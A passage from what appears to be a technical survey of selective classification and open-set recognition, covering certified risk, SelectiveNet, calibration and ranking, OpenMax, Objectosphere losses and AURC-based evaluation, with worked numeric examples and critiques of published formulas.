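| Top-1 | 5% | 42.8% | 48.8% |
| Top-1 | 10% | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Top-1 | 20% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| Top-5 | 1% | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| Top-5 | 2% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Top-5 | 5% | 82.6% | 88.5% |

The error on the test images stayed below the target in every row. For ResNet-50 with a 2% target in the top-5 task, it was 1.89%. However, the certified risks in the paper are lower than its formula seems to allow. In the ResNet-50 example, the method accepted roughly 14,800 of the images used to choose the threshold and got 1.81% of them wrong. The formula then gives a certified risk of about 2.3%, but the paper reports 2.0%. The reported coverage is therefore probably somewhat too high for a strict 99.9% guarantee.

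The guarantee also requires the labelled examples and later inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. If a bank certifies a cheque reader on clean scans, the guarantee no longer applies once dust settles on the scanner. It also doesn't cover letters if the labelled examples contained only digits. Later conformal methods, mentioned in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), also use labelled examples held back from training to set the accuracy of a finished model's answers. Some researchers have applied these methods to text answers.

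Even when the assumption holds, the certified risk is an average over all the inputs the system answers. Suppose it answers 900 inputs from one group of people with a 0.5% error rate and 100 from another with a 5.5% error rate. The overall risk is 1%, but members of the smaller group face 11 times the risk of those in the larger group. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, warn that rejection can widen such differences.

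### The score to beat

The coverage in the table depends on the confidence score, which in these tests was the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed this score as a simple baseline for more elaborate methods to beat, but warned that it is misleading when read on its own as a probability.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call the maximum softmax probability "softmax response". They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times on one input with random units switched off and measures how much the probability of the top class varies. The two did almost equally well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, softmax response gave about 10% top-1 errors and dropout gave more than 20%. Dropout is also much slower because of the repeated runs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) still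 describes the maximum softmax probability as the most popular score of its kind.

### Training the selector with the classifier

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) trains a network for a chosen coverage. An ordinary network's training includes inputs that the system will later decline, and they compared such a network to a student who prepares all ten topics for an exam that requires answers on only five. SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head f gives a label. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers when this is above 0.5. The auxiliary head h also predicts labels but is used only during training.

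For a target coverage c, the loss for the first two heads is

L(f, g) = selective risk + λ·max(0, c − coverage)².

Both quantities follow the formulas given earlier, except that g can be a fraction, so an example with g = 0.7 counts as 70% answered. The second term stops the network from lowering its risk by declining nearly everything. SelectiveNet uses λ = 32, so with a target coverage of 80%, the penalty is 0.32 at 70% actual coverage but only 0.003 at 79%.

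This loss alone would let the network concentrate on some of the examples before it had learned useful features from all of them, and it might settle on the wrong ones. The auxiliary head therefore trains on every example with an ordinary loss L(h), and the full training objective is

L = α·L(f, g) + (1 − α)·L(h), with α = 0.5.

Coverage on new images still misses the target. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images. An ordinary network with a threshold chosen on its training images answered only 64%, since networks are usually more confident on images from their training set. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by adjusting the threshold on fresh images. They only count rejections, so the images need no labels. With 5,000 images, the true coverage is within 1.9 percentage points of the target at 95% confidence.

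After this correction, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than the same kind of network with a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. At 80% coverage of CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's selective risk was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for the thresholded network, or about 69 errors compared with 84 in 8,000 answers. At 95% coverage, the risks were 4.16% for SelectiveNet and 4.55% for the thresholded network.

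Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, tested whether the selection head explained this improvement. They studied SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, a method that relabels uncertain examples during training. They kept the trained classifiers but ranked the inputs by the classifier's own scores instead of the special selection output. This improved the results by a significant margin on every dataset and at every coverage. They concluded that the methods had done well because their training produced a classifier that generalised better. The exam comparison may therefore explain less than it seems to, because the selection output was worse at choosing which inputs to answer than the classifier's ordinary scores. Feng and colleagues got further gains by adding a term based on the entropy of the class probabilities to the training loss.

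### What 523 classifiers show

A better classifier doesn't always have a better confidence score, however. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured 523 existing ImageNet classifiers, mainly using the maximum softmax probability as the score. Some vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, gave the best results. One reached 99% top-1 accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. These accuracies were measured on test images, without the guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv computed.

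EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, because even its most confident predictions included too many errors. The vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM is smaller and had lower overall accuracy, but it stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%. Someone who chose between the two by overall accuracy would pick the wrong one for a task that allows few errors.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, improved the ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones more than any other training method they tested. It often did so even when the imitated network ranked its own predictions much worse.

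### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers, so that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with costs, but a system that only ranks its predictions does not. Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can remove any of its errors without removing every prediction. Model B is right 40% of the time and gives 0.6 to every right prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. Its scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all its errors and leaves a coverage of 40%.

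Many calibration methods apply an increasing function to a finished score. This keeps the predictions in the same order, and the curve of accuracy against coverage depends only on that order, as Jones and colleagues note. Histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, can make the curve worse because it creates ties.

Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, works on the logits instead. It divides all of them by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. This never changes the predicted label. With two classes it doesn't change the order of the inputs either, because the larger probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which depends only on the difference Δ between the two logits. With three or more classes, the order can change:

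| Logits | Largest probability, T = 1 | Largest probability, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −20) | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.859 | 0.987 |

For the first input, only one class comes close to the top class, with a logit 2 points lower. For the second, two classes do, each with a logit 2.5 points lower. At T = 1, these two classes have more combined probability than the single closer one, so the first input has the higher top-class probability. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of a distant class faster than that of a close one, so the order reverses once T falls below 0.72.

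Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently and greatly improved the ranking of predictions on ImageNet. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, which may explain part of the difference. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that swaps must be rare, because the confidence curves of two inputs cross only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because two inputs swap places whenever their curves cross at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one. In the example, every temperature below 0.72 produces a swap. How often swaps occur has to be measured.

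The maximum softmax probability is therefore sensitive to the scale of the logits, which *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* treats as a serious defect. It proposes margin-based scores computed from the raw logits. The simplest margin is the difference between the two largest logits. In the example, it is 2 for the first input and 2.5 for the second, and dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which input has the larger margin.

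Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested more than 20 tunable scores of this general kind, computed from the logits of trained networks, on 84 ImageNet classifiers. After tuning, classifiers with similar accuracy had similar selective performance, including some that earlier studies had found very poor at selective classification. The networks that improved most tended to be underconfident. This suggests that failures like that of EfficientNet-V2-XL can come from the score's formula, while the logits already contain the information needed to rank the predictions well. It also fits Feng and colleagues' finding, since once the score is good, nearly all the remaining differences in selective performance come from the classifier's accuracy.

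### The distance from the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot compared real systems with an ideal one that accepts all of a classifier's correct predictions before any of its wrong ones. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is greater than a. The digit classifier in the table of ten images had 70% accuracy. At 80% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%, and the classifier reached 6/8, or 75%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

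They divide such gaps into parts with different causes:

- **Noise:** some inputs have no certain label, so even the best classifier gets some of them wrong.
- **Approximation:** the classifier is too simple or too poorly fitted to match the best one.
- **Ranking:** the confidence score puts some likely errors above likely right answers.
- **Sampling:** a finite test set gives an inexact estimate.
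- **Training and shift:** the optimisation was imperfect, or the inputs have changed since training.

The earlier example with coin-flip labels below 4 shows two of these. The classifier with θ = 7 is right 80% of the time, so the ideal accuracy at 80% coverage is 100%. But only 60% of the inputs have certain labels, so at least a quarter of the accepted inputs must have coin-flip labels, and even a perfect ranking reaches only 87.5%. A threshold on the distance from 7 accepts all the coin flips and reaches 75%. Noise accounts for half of the 25-point gap from the ideal, and ranking accounts for the other half, which a better score could remove.

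Rabanser and Papernot prove only that the parts add up to at least the gap, and they note that one change, such as a larger network, can reduce several parts at once. In their experiments, the gap was larger for small networks and for images that human annotators disagreed on how to label. Of the scoring methods they compared on CIFAR-100, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Averaging can change the ranking of predictions in ways that rescaling one network's output can't, but it takes five times the computation.

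They also describe a test for ranking errors, in which an engineer trains a second model to predict whether the classifier will be right on each input. If the second model predicts this better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the score leaves out information that could improve the ranking. Franc and colleagues similarly train such a model, which they use as the confidence score.

Rabanser and Papernot added artificial corruptions to CIFAR-10 images and found that the gap between the accuracy curve and the ideal grew as the corruption became more severe. The gap was also larger on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. In Cattelan and Silva's ImageNet tests, however, selective performance fell no more than expected from the loss of accuracy. Both findings can be true, since less accurate classifiers tend to have larger gaps even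 on clean data. If a certified threshold stays fixed, a loss of accuracy alone can raise the error rate among the answers above the target. Rabanser and Papernot did not study inputs that belong to none of the known classes, which they left to future work.

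## Open-set recognition and the unknown class, 2013 to 2018

A certified threshold loses its guarantee when inputs arrive from classes that the labelled examples didn't contain. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) complained that almost all tests in computer vision left such inputs out. They described open-set recognition, where unknown classes can turn up during testing, as a "more realistic scenario". For example, a program that helps a biologist find one species of fish will also get pictures of everything else in the water. A face-verification system looks for one person, and anyone else could be an impostor.

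Collecting examples of inputs that a system should not recognise helps only up to a point. The Vision and Security Technology Lab in Colorado Springs, where much of this research took place, argues that researchers may sample tens of thousands of classes of interest but can never sample every possible negative input.

In this literature, a "realistic" test is one that contains classes absent from training. Its unknown inputs need not be as frequent as they would be in use, or look like the ones a real system would meet. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that the "unknown" classes in any test are known classes that the experimenter has kept out of training. Negative images outnumber positive ones by 14.5 to 1 in one of their tests and by 211 to 1 in another. Both ratios follow from the number of classes in the test and are not estimates of what a working camera would see.

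### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues measured how far a test departs from the closed-set case with a quantity they called openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. With 10 training classes, the same 10 as targets and 50 test classes, openness is 1 − √(20/60), or about 42%. It is zero when the test contains only the 10 known classes, and 80% with 500 test classes. The square root slows the growth. Without it, openness would be 67% with 50 test classes and 96% with 500.

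Openness depends on which classes the experimenter counts as targets. In one experiment, each of 88 classes was the target in turn, and the system trained on that class and 30 others. The reported openness of 42% comes from counting all 88 classes as targets. Counting one target and 31 training classes for each classifier would give about 17%.

Openness also does not depend on what the unknown classes look like. A digit classifier tested on 40 unseen classes has an openness of 42% whether those classes are letters or vehicles, although letters are much easier to mistake for digits.

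### Open space risk

The second idea in the paper concerns where a classifier gives its labels. Far from all training data, in what Scheirer and colleagues call open space, there is no good basis for giving an input any known label. They defined open space risk as the share of the positively labelled space that is open:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the system gives the label and 0 elsewhere, S is a large ball containing all the training data, and O is the open space inside S. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined "far" more exactly by putting a small ball of fixed radius around every known training example and counting the rest of S as open space.

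In the earlier example of two overlapping classes on a number line, the classifier labelled every input above 0 positive, and nearly all the training data lay between −4 and 4. If S runs from −100 to 100, the positive label covers 100 units, and 96 of them are far from the data, so the open space risk is 96%. A second cut-off at 5 reduces it to 20%, and one at 4 reduces it to zero. Dubuisson and Masson's distance limit of 1993 had a similar effect.

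A system could get zero risk by labelling almost nothing, so the training objective also includes the error on known data. The learner chooses the function f that minimizes

R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f)

where R_E is the training error and λ sets its weight.

The ratio compares volumes, so it treats every point in open space as equally important. Scheirer and colleagues based this on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. They called the formula only one theoretical possibility. A better formula might include how common each class is, but nobody knows how common the unknown classes are.

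### A second plane

A linear support vector machine, or SVM, computes a weighted sum of the input's measurements, adds a constant, and gives the positive label when the result is above zero. The inputs where the result is exactly zero form a plane, and everything on one side of it, an unbounded region called a half-space, gets the positive label. Training places the plane to make the gap between the positive and negative examples as wide as possible, but doesn't limit how far from the examples the label applies. In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, an SVM separates dogs from frogs and birds, and labels a raccoon a dog because it falls on the dog side of the plane.

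In high dimensions, nearly all of a half-space is open space. Suppose the training data fill a ball, S is a ball with the same centre and twice the radius, and the plane runs through that centre. With d measurements per input, the open space risk is 1 − (1/2)^d, which is about 99.9% for d = 10.

Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane, parallel to the first, and gives the label only to inputs between the two. Training has four steps:

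1. Train an ordinary linear SVM and compute its score for every training example.
2. Place the planes so that they just enclose all the positive examples.
3. Move each plane in or out, one training example at a time, to lower the sum of open space risk and training error.
4. Shift the planes slightly into the gaps between neighbouring examples, by amounts that the user sets.

For this machine, the main part of the open space risk is w/w₊ + w₊/w, where w is the distance between the planes and w₊ is the distance needed to enclose the positive examples. The sum is 2 when the two distances are equal and 2.5 when w is twice or half w₊. It therefore grows when the region is too narrow or too wide.

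Scheirer and colleagues define open space risk as the share of the positively labelled space that is open, and by this definition the risk of such a slab approaches 100% as S grows. They state that it approaches zero, which is true of the slab's share of S. For example, let the positive data fill the upper half of a disc of radius 1, and let S be a disc of radius 100. A half-plane labels an area of 15,708 as positive. A slab of thickness 1 labels an area of only 200, but 99.2% of that is still open space because the slab is unbounded in the other direction. One of their experiments used 3,780 measurements per image, so the slab limited one direction and left 3,779 unbounded. They called the machine only a first step and planned to move on to methods with a bounded region.

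### Tests on objects and faces

For object recognition, Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. They took the positive test images from the same collection and the negative ones from ImageNet. In the smaller test, with 88 classes, each classifier trained on 70 images of its own class and 14 from each of five others. It was then tested on 30 positive images and 435 negatives from all 87 other classes. In the larger test, with 212 classes, each classifier trained on 30 positive images and five from each of six other classes, and the test had 6,330 negatives.

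Accuracy is a poor measure when negatives are so common. A classifier that finds one of 100 positives and raises no false alarms on 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate. Scheirer and colleagues therefore used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of positives that the system finds). This classifier's F-measure is 2%.

The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison. The version trained with negative examples also beat SVMs with curved boundaries in all but one comparison. All the classifiers did worse as openness rose from 42% to 82%. At 82%, the 1-vs-set machine produced 8,129 fewer false positives than the linear SVM.

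For faces, Scheirer and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs of public figures. The system had to verify 12 people, each with at least 50 photographs. When the test contained only those 12, the 1-vs-set machine and the SVM had similarly high scores. When they added up to 82 impostors, which raised openness to 52%, the 1-vs-set machine did much better than the SVM.

These results don't show how much the second plane contributed. The 1-vs-set machine also moves the first plane, which has the same effect as raising the threshold of an ordinary SVM. Scheirer and colleagues found that the machine usually did better when the first plane moved towards the positive examples. They also found that the second plane's position mattered, but they didn't test an SVM with a tuned threshold, so some of the advantage may come from a stricter threshold.

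### OpenMax, step by step

A bounded region requires a score that falls in every direction away from the data. In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) called such a score a compact abating probability. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) studied recognition with several known classes. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) built the Extreme Value Machine, which surrounds selected training examples with regions of falling probability.

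*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function in a trained network without retraining. It treats the network's logits, together called the activation vector, as a description of how the image relates to every class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high ones for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs. If an image has a high "hammerhead" logit but low logits for other sharks and whales, it may not show a hammerhead.

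The preparation uses training images that the network labels correctly:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of its images. The result is the mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean of its class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, 20 of them in the main experiments. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, suggests this family of curves.

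The fitted curve for class j gives a number F_j(d) between 0 and 1 for an image at distance d from the class mean. The number is near 0 if the distance is ordinary and near 1 if it is greater than that of almost any training example.

When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them, where α = 10 worked best. The class at rank i keeps this fraction of its logit v_j:

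w_j = 1 − ((α − i)/α)·F_j(d_j)

The top class can therefore lose up to 90% of its logit, the second up to 80%, and the tenth nothing. OpenMax adds up everything it has removed and makes the total the score of an extra class, "unknown":

v_0 = Σ v_j·(1 − w_j)

It then applies the softmax to all the scores, including v_0. The system declines if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F_j in place of F_j. That would reduce the scores of typical images most, which is the opposite of what the text describes.)

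Suppose a digit network usually gives an image of a 7 logits of 10 for "7", 6 for "1" and 0 for the other digits. A typical 7 lies close to the mean for its class, so let F be 0.05 for "7". It lies far from the mean for "1", so let F be 1 there. The score for "7" falls from 10 to 9.55, the score for "1" falls from 6 to 1.2, and "unknown" gets 5.25. The probability of "7" is 98.6%, almost the same as the 98.2% from the ordinary softmax.

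Suppose a fooling image has a logit of 10 for "7" and 0 for every other class. The softmax gives "7" a probability of 99.96%. But the missing response for "1" puts the image far from the mean for "7", so F is high, say 0.95. The score for "7" then falls to 1.45, the score for "unknown" is 8.55, and the probability of "unknown" is 99.7%.

### OpenMax on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult tested the method on AlexNet, a network that labels about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The test set had 50,000 images from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images from 360 classes that ImageNet had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images.

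OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine on the same activation vectors. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Its gain over the unmodified network was 12.3 points, so thresholding softmax alone accounted for about two thirds of it.

Half the images that the system should have rejected were fooling images, and OpenMax was much better at rejecting these than at rejecting images of real unknown classes. For one fooling image of a baseball, the probability of "baseball" fell from 1.0 to 0.00, and for one of a hammerhead, the probability of "hammerhead" fell from 0.98 to 0.00. For a real photograph of a baseball, the probability of "baseball" stayed at 0.94. For a photograph of rocks, an unknown class, it rose from 0.15 to 0.17.

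Bendale and Boult explain that the search for a fooling image raises the score of one class without adjusting the scores of related classes to match. But Nguyen and colleagues made their images to fool an ordinary network, and someone targeting OpenMax could also try to imitate the pattern of related scores. Bendale and Boult argue that this would be much harder because it means controlling 999 other scores, but they didn't test it.

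OpenMax can also introduce errors on known classes. In their supplement, Bendale and Boult show a mushroom that the softmax labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9991 but OpenMax rejected. OpenMax also changed a correct "police van" label to "ambulance". Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made the system reject more unknown and fooling images, but also more valid ones, and the F-measure fell.

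Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one. ImageNet's 2012 list of classes has no subway trains, and OpenMax labelled one a streetcar with a probability of 0.64, up from 0.52 with the softmax. They expect the same failure with adversarial images, which contain small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong label, when the wrong class resembles the true one. A hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark has an activation vector close to normal for a great white, so OpenMax accepts it, but one altered to be classified as a scuba diver probably has a vector unusual enough to reject. They left adversarial images out of the main test because the result would have depended on which pairs of classes they chose.

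### What a bounded region guarantees

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, and the example above shows why. OpenMax moves up to nine-tenths of the top class's logit to "unknown". When F is above 0.56, it moves more than half of a positive logit, so "unknown" scores higher than the class. F rises with distance from the class mean, so the network can assign the label only within a limited distance of that mean. The softmax has no such limit, because raising the largest logit always raises the probability of its class.

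The proof limits the size of the accepted region, but it doesn't show that images of unknown classes fall outside it. On the number line, a cut-off at 4 leaves a positive region from 0 to 4 and an open space risk of zero. If the inputs of an unknown class are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and variance 1, about 93% of them fall between 0 and 4, and the system labels them positive.

A high open space risk can also be harmless. Without the second cut-off the risk was 96%, but if no inputs above 4 arrive, adding the cut-off changes no decisions. The practical harm depends on the share of unknown inputs that land in the accepted region. Open space risk doesn't measure that share, because it is a ratio of volumes and doesn't account for where the unknown inputs are.

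A neural network adds a further gap, because the region is in the space of activation vectors and the inputs are images. A network can map very different images to almost the same vector. In 2015, Bendale and Boult proved that a limit on open space risk in the features also applies to the original measurements if the features are a linear transformation of them. A deep network isn't linear, so this result doesn't cover it, and the OpenMax theorem is only about activation vectors. The subway train shows the practical consequence. Mukhoti and colleagues found that two standard networks put pictures of clothing in the same region as digits, so an unknown input can fall in a known class's region even when a person would see no resemblance.

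A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The 2015 paper proves that some threshold always reduces open space risk to zero, but warns that the system may then have "minimal or no generalization ability". For example, a system that accepts only exact copies of its training images has no open space risk, but it can't recognize new images of the classes it was trained on.

The theorem rules out one kind of failure, a confident label arbitrarily far from the data in feature space. Rejecting unknown images that the network maps close to a known class requires changing the features.

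### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

One way to change the features is to train the network on examples of things it should reject. Researchers call the classes of these examples known unknowns, and they call classes that first appear when the system is in use unknown unknowns. Günther and colleagues (2017) applied the distinction to face recognition, where the known unknowns are people the system has seen but doesn't need to identify, such as the staff of a building, and the unknown unknowns are people it has never seen. They found that thresholding the Extreme Value Machine's probabilities worked better than thresholding ordinary similarity scores.

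The simplest use of known unknowns is a background class, an extra output that the network is trained to choose for the background examples. Object detectors use this to dismiss parts of an image that contain nothing of interest. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) identifies a forerunner in a digit reader from 1990, which added a constant to the denominator of the softmax. The constant acts as a fixed score for "none of the above". The ordinary softmax gives a top probability of 67% both for logits of 10, 9 and 8 and for logits of −8, −9 and −10. With a fixed score of 0 added, the first set still gives 67%, but the second gives 0.03%.

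Dhamija and colleagues object that a background class forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, whatever they look like. They trained a network on MNIST digits with handwritten letters as the background class, then tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. Most fell in the background region, but many overlapped with the digits, and the network gave some of these a high probability of being digits.

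### Flat probabilities and short feature vectors

Their alternative has no extra output. It teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it gets a background example. With C known classes and softmax probabilities p_1 to p_C, the Entropic Open-Set loss is

−log p_c for a training example of known class c,

−(1/C)·(log p_1 + … + log p_C) for a background example.

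The second line is lowest when every probability is 1/C, which gives a loss of 2.30 for ten digits. If the network gives one digit 91% and the others 1% each, the loss is 4.15. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability can then reject inputs with flat probabilities.

Dhamija and colleagues also noticed that unknown inputs tend to produce short feature vectors, even in ordinary networks. The feature vector is the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits, and its length, ‖F‖, measures how strongly the network responds to the input. In an ordinary network trained on digits, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. If the last layer multiplies the features by weights without adding constants, a vector of length zero makes every logit zero and every class equally probable.

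Their Objectosphere loss uses this by adding a second penalty:

λ·max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a known example,

λ·‖F‖² for a background example.

The first line pushes the length of the feature vectors above a minimum ξ for known inputs, and the second pulls it towards zero for background inputs. After this training, the average length was 77 for digits and 2 for Devanagari characters, although the training data contained no Devanagari. The system can also multiply the softmax probability by the length of the feature vector and apply its threshold to the product.

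The table shows the share of known test images that each system accepted and labelled correctly, at the threshold where it wrongly accepted 1% of the unknown images. Each value is a point on what Dhamija and colleagues call the open-set classification rate curve. The softmax networks had no background examples. The other digit networks had handwritten letters as background, and the other CIFAR-10 networks had half the broad categories of CIFAR-100. The remaining half served as unknowns.

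| Known classes | Unknown images | Softmax | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | – |
| Digits | Typeface letters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | – |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
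| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |

The new losses helped most with Devanagari characters. The typeface letters are a weaker test of unknown unknowns, because the network had trained on the same letters in handwriting. The gains on photographs were much smaller. Against the unseen half of CIFAR-100, Objectosphere was less than two points better than a background class, and most of the further gain came from multiplying by the length. Even then, the system lost more than half its correct answers when it was set to reject 99% of the unknown images. When the unknowns were house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than the plain softmax.

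*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applied both losses to identifying chemical substances from the light they scatter, rather than to image recognition. With 20 amino acids as the known classes, Objectosphere produced 89% fewer inconclusive results than the Entropic Open-Set loss.

Dhamija and colleagues prove that their losses are lowest when the class probabilities are equal, but the proof covers only the background examples used in training. Whether the network also gives equal probabilities to other unknown inputs depends on the choice of background. A digit network trained with letters as background also rejected photographs, but one trained with photographs did not reliably reject letters. Letters share strokes and curves with digits, so the network has to learn finer differences to reject them, such as what separates a 1 from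 an I, than it needs to reject photographs.

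## How to score a classifier that may decline, 2018 to 2026

Suppose two classifiers label the same ten images. Classifier A mislabels the images it ranks first and fourth by confidence, while classifier B mislabels those it ranks eighth, ninth and tenth. On an ordinary test, A has the higher closed-set accuracy, at 80% to B's 70%. The table shows how each classifier does when it labels only the images it is most confident about.

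| Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/1 = 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 1/2 = 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 1/3 = 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 2/4 = 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 2/5 = 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 2/6 = 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 2/7 = 29% | 0% |
| 80% | 2/8 = 25% | 1/8 = 13% |
| 90% | 2/9 = 22% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 100% | 2/10 = 20% | 3/10 = 30% |

At 50% coverage, A gets two of its five answers wrong and B gets all five right. B has the lower risk at every coverage up to 80%, and the two have equal risk at 90%. A has the lower risk only at full coverage (the bottom row), which is the only case that closed-set accuracy measures.

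### One number for the whole curve

A plot of selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold, is a risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, noted that researchers had no agreed way to compare confidence scores and proposed the area under this curve, or AURC. For n test inputs,

AURC = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

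where r_k is the selective risk when the system answers the k inputs with the highest confidence. Lower is better. A's AURC is 0.40 and B's is 0.065.

Even a perfect ranking leaves some area, because at full coverage the system has to answer the inputs it gets wrong. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of the ideal ranking, which puts every error last. For a large test set and an overall error rate r, the ideal AURC is about

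r + (1 − r)·ln(1 − r).

The excess AURC is a classifier's AURC minus the AURC it would have with an ideal ranking, which puts all its errors last. B has the ideal ranking, so its excess is zero. A's two errors would give an AURC of 0.031 if they came last, so its excess is 0.37. In a larger example, a CIFAR-100 network had an error rate of 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage. With an ideal ranking, it would have made no errors until coverage passed 71%, and its AURC would have been 0.048.

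Geifman and colleagues used the excess to track how well a CIFAR-100 network ranked its labels by confidence during training. The ranking kept improving among the 5,000 test images with the lowest confidence. Among the 5,000 with the highest confidence, it improved until about the 130th pass through the training data and then got worse, so that the finished network was one of the worst versions at ranking them.

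The excess AURC is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking, but it still depends on accuracy. If confidence is random, selective risk is about the error rate r at every coverage, so the AURC is r and the excess is −(1 − r)·ln(1 − r). That is 0.09 for a classifier with 10% errors and 0.25 for one with 30%, although their confidence scores are equally useless. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a remedy that rescales AURC to run between the values for a random ranking and an ideal one. A falls outside this range because its AURC is higher than the 0.20 that random confidence would give it.

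The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also depends on small choices in the calculation. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/n to 1 because selective risk is undefined at zero coverage. The study uses a different softmax temperature for each of its five test sets, so pooling the predictions mixes confidence values from different scales. According to the paper, the AURC of the pooled predictions can therefore differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs.

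### A few confident mistakes

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to errors at high confidence. The weights are easier to see if AURC is written as a weighted sum over individual errors, much as Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, do. An error at rank k raises every selective risk from r_k onwards, so it adds

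(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) / n.

With ten images, an error at rank 1 adds 0.29 to the AURC and an error at rank 10 adds 0.01. A's most confident mistake therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of its AURC. With 10,000 images, an error at rank 1 adds about twice as much as one at rank 100 and 14 times as much as one at rank 5,000.

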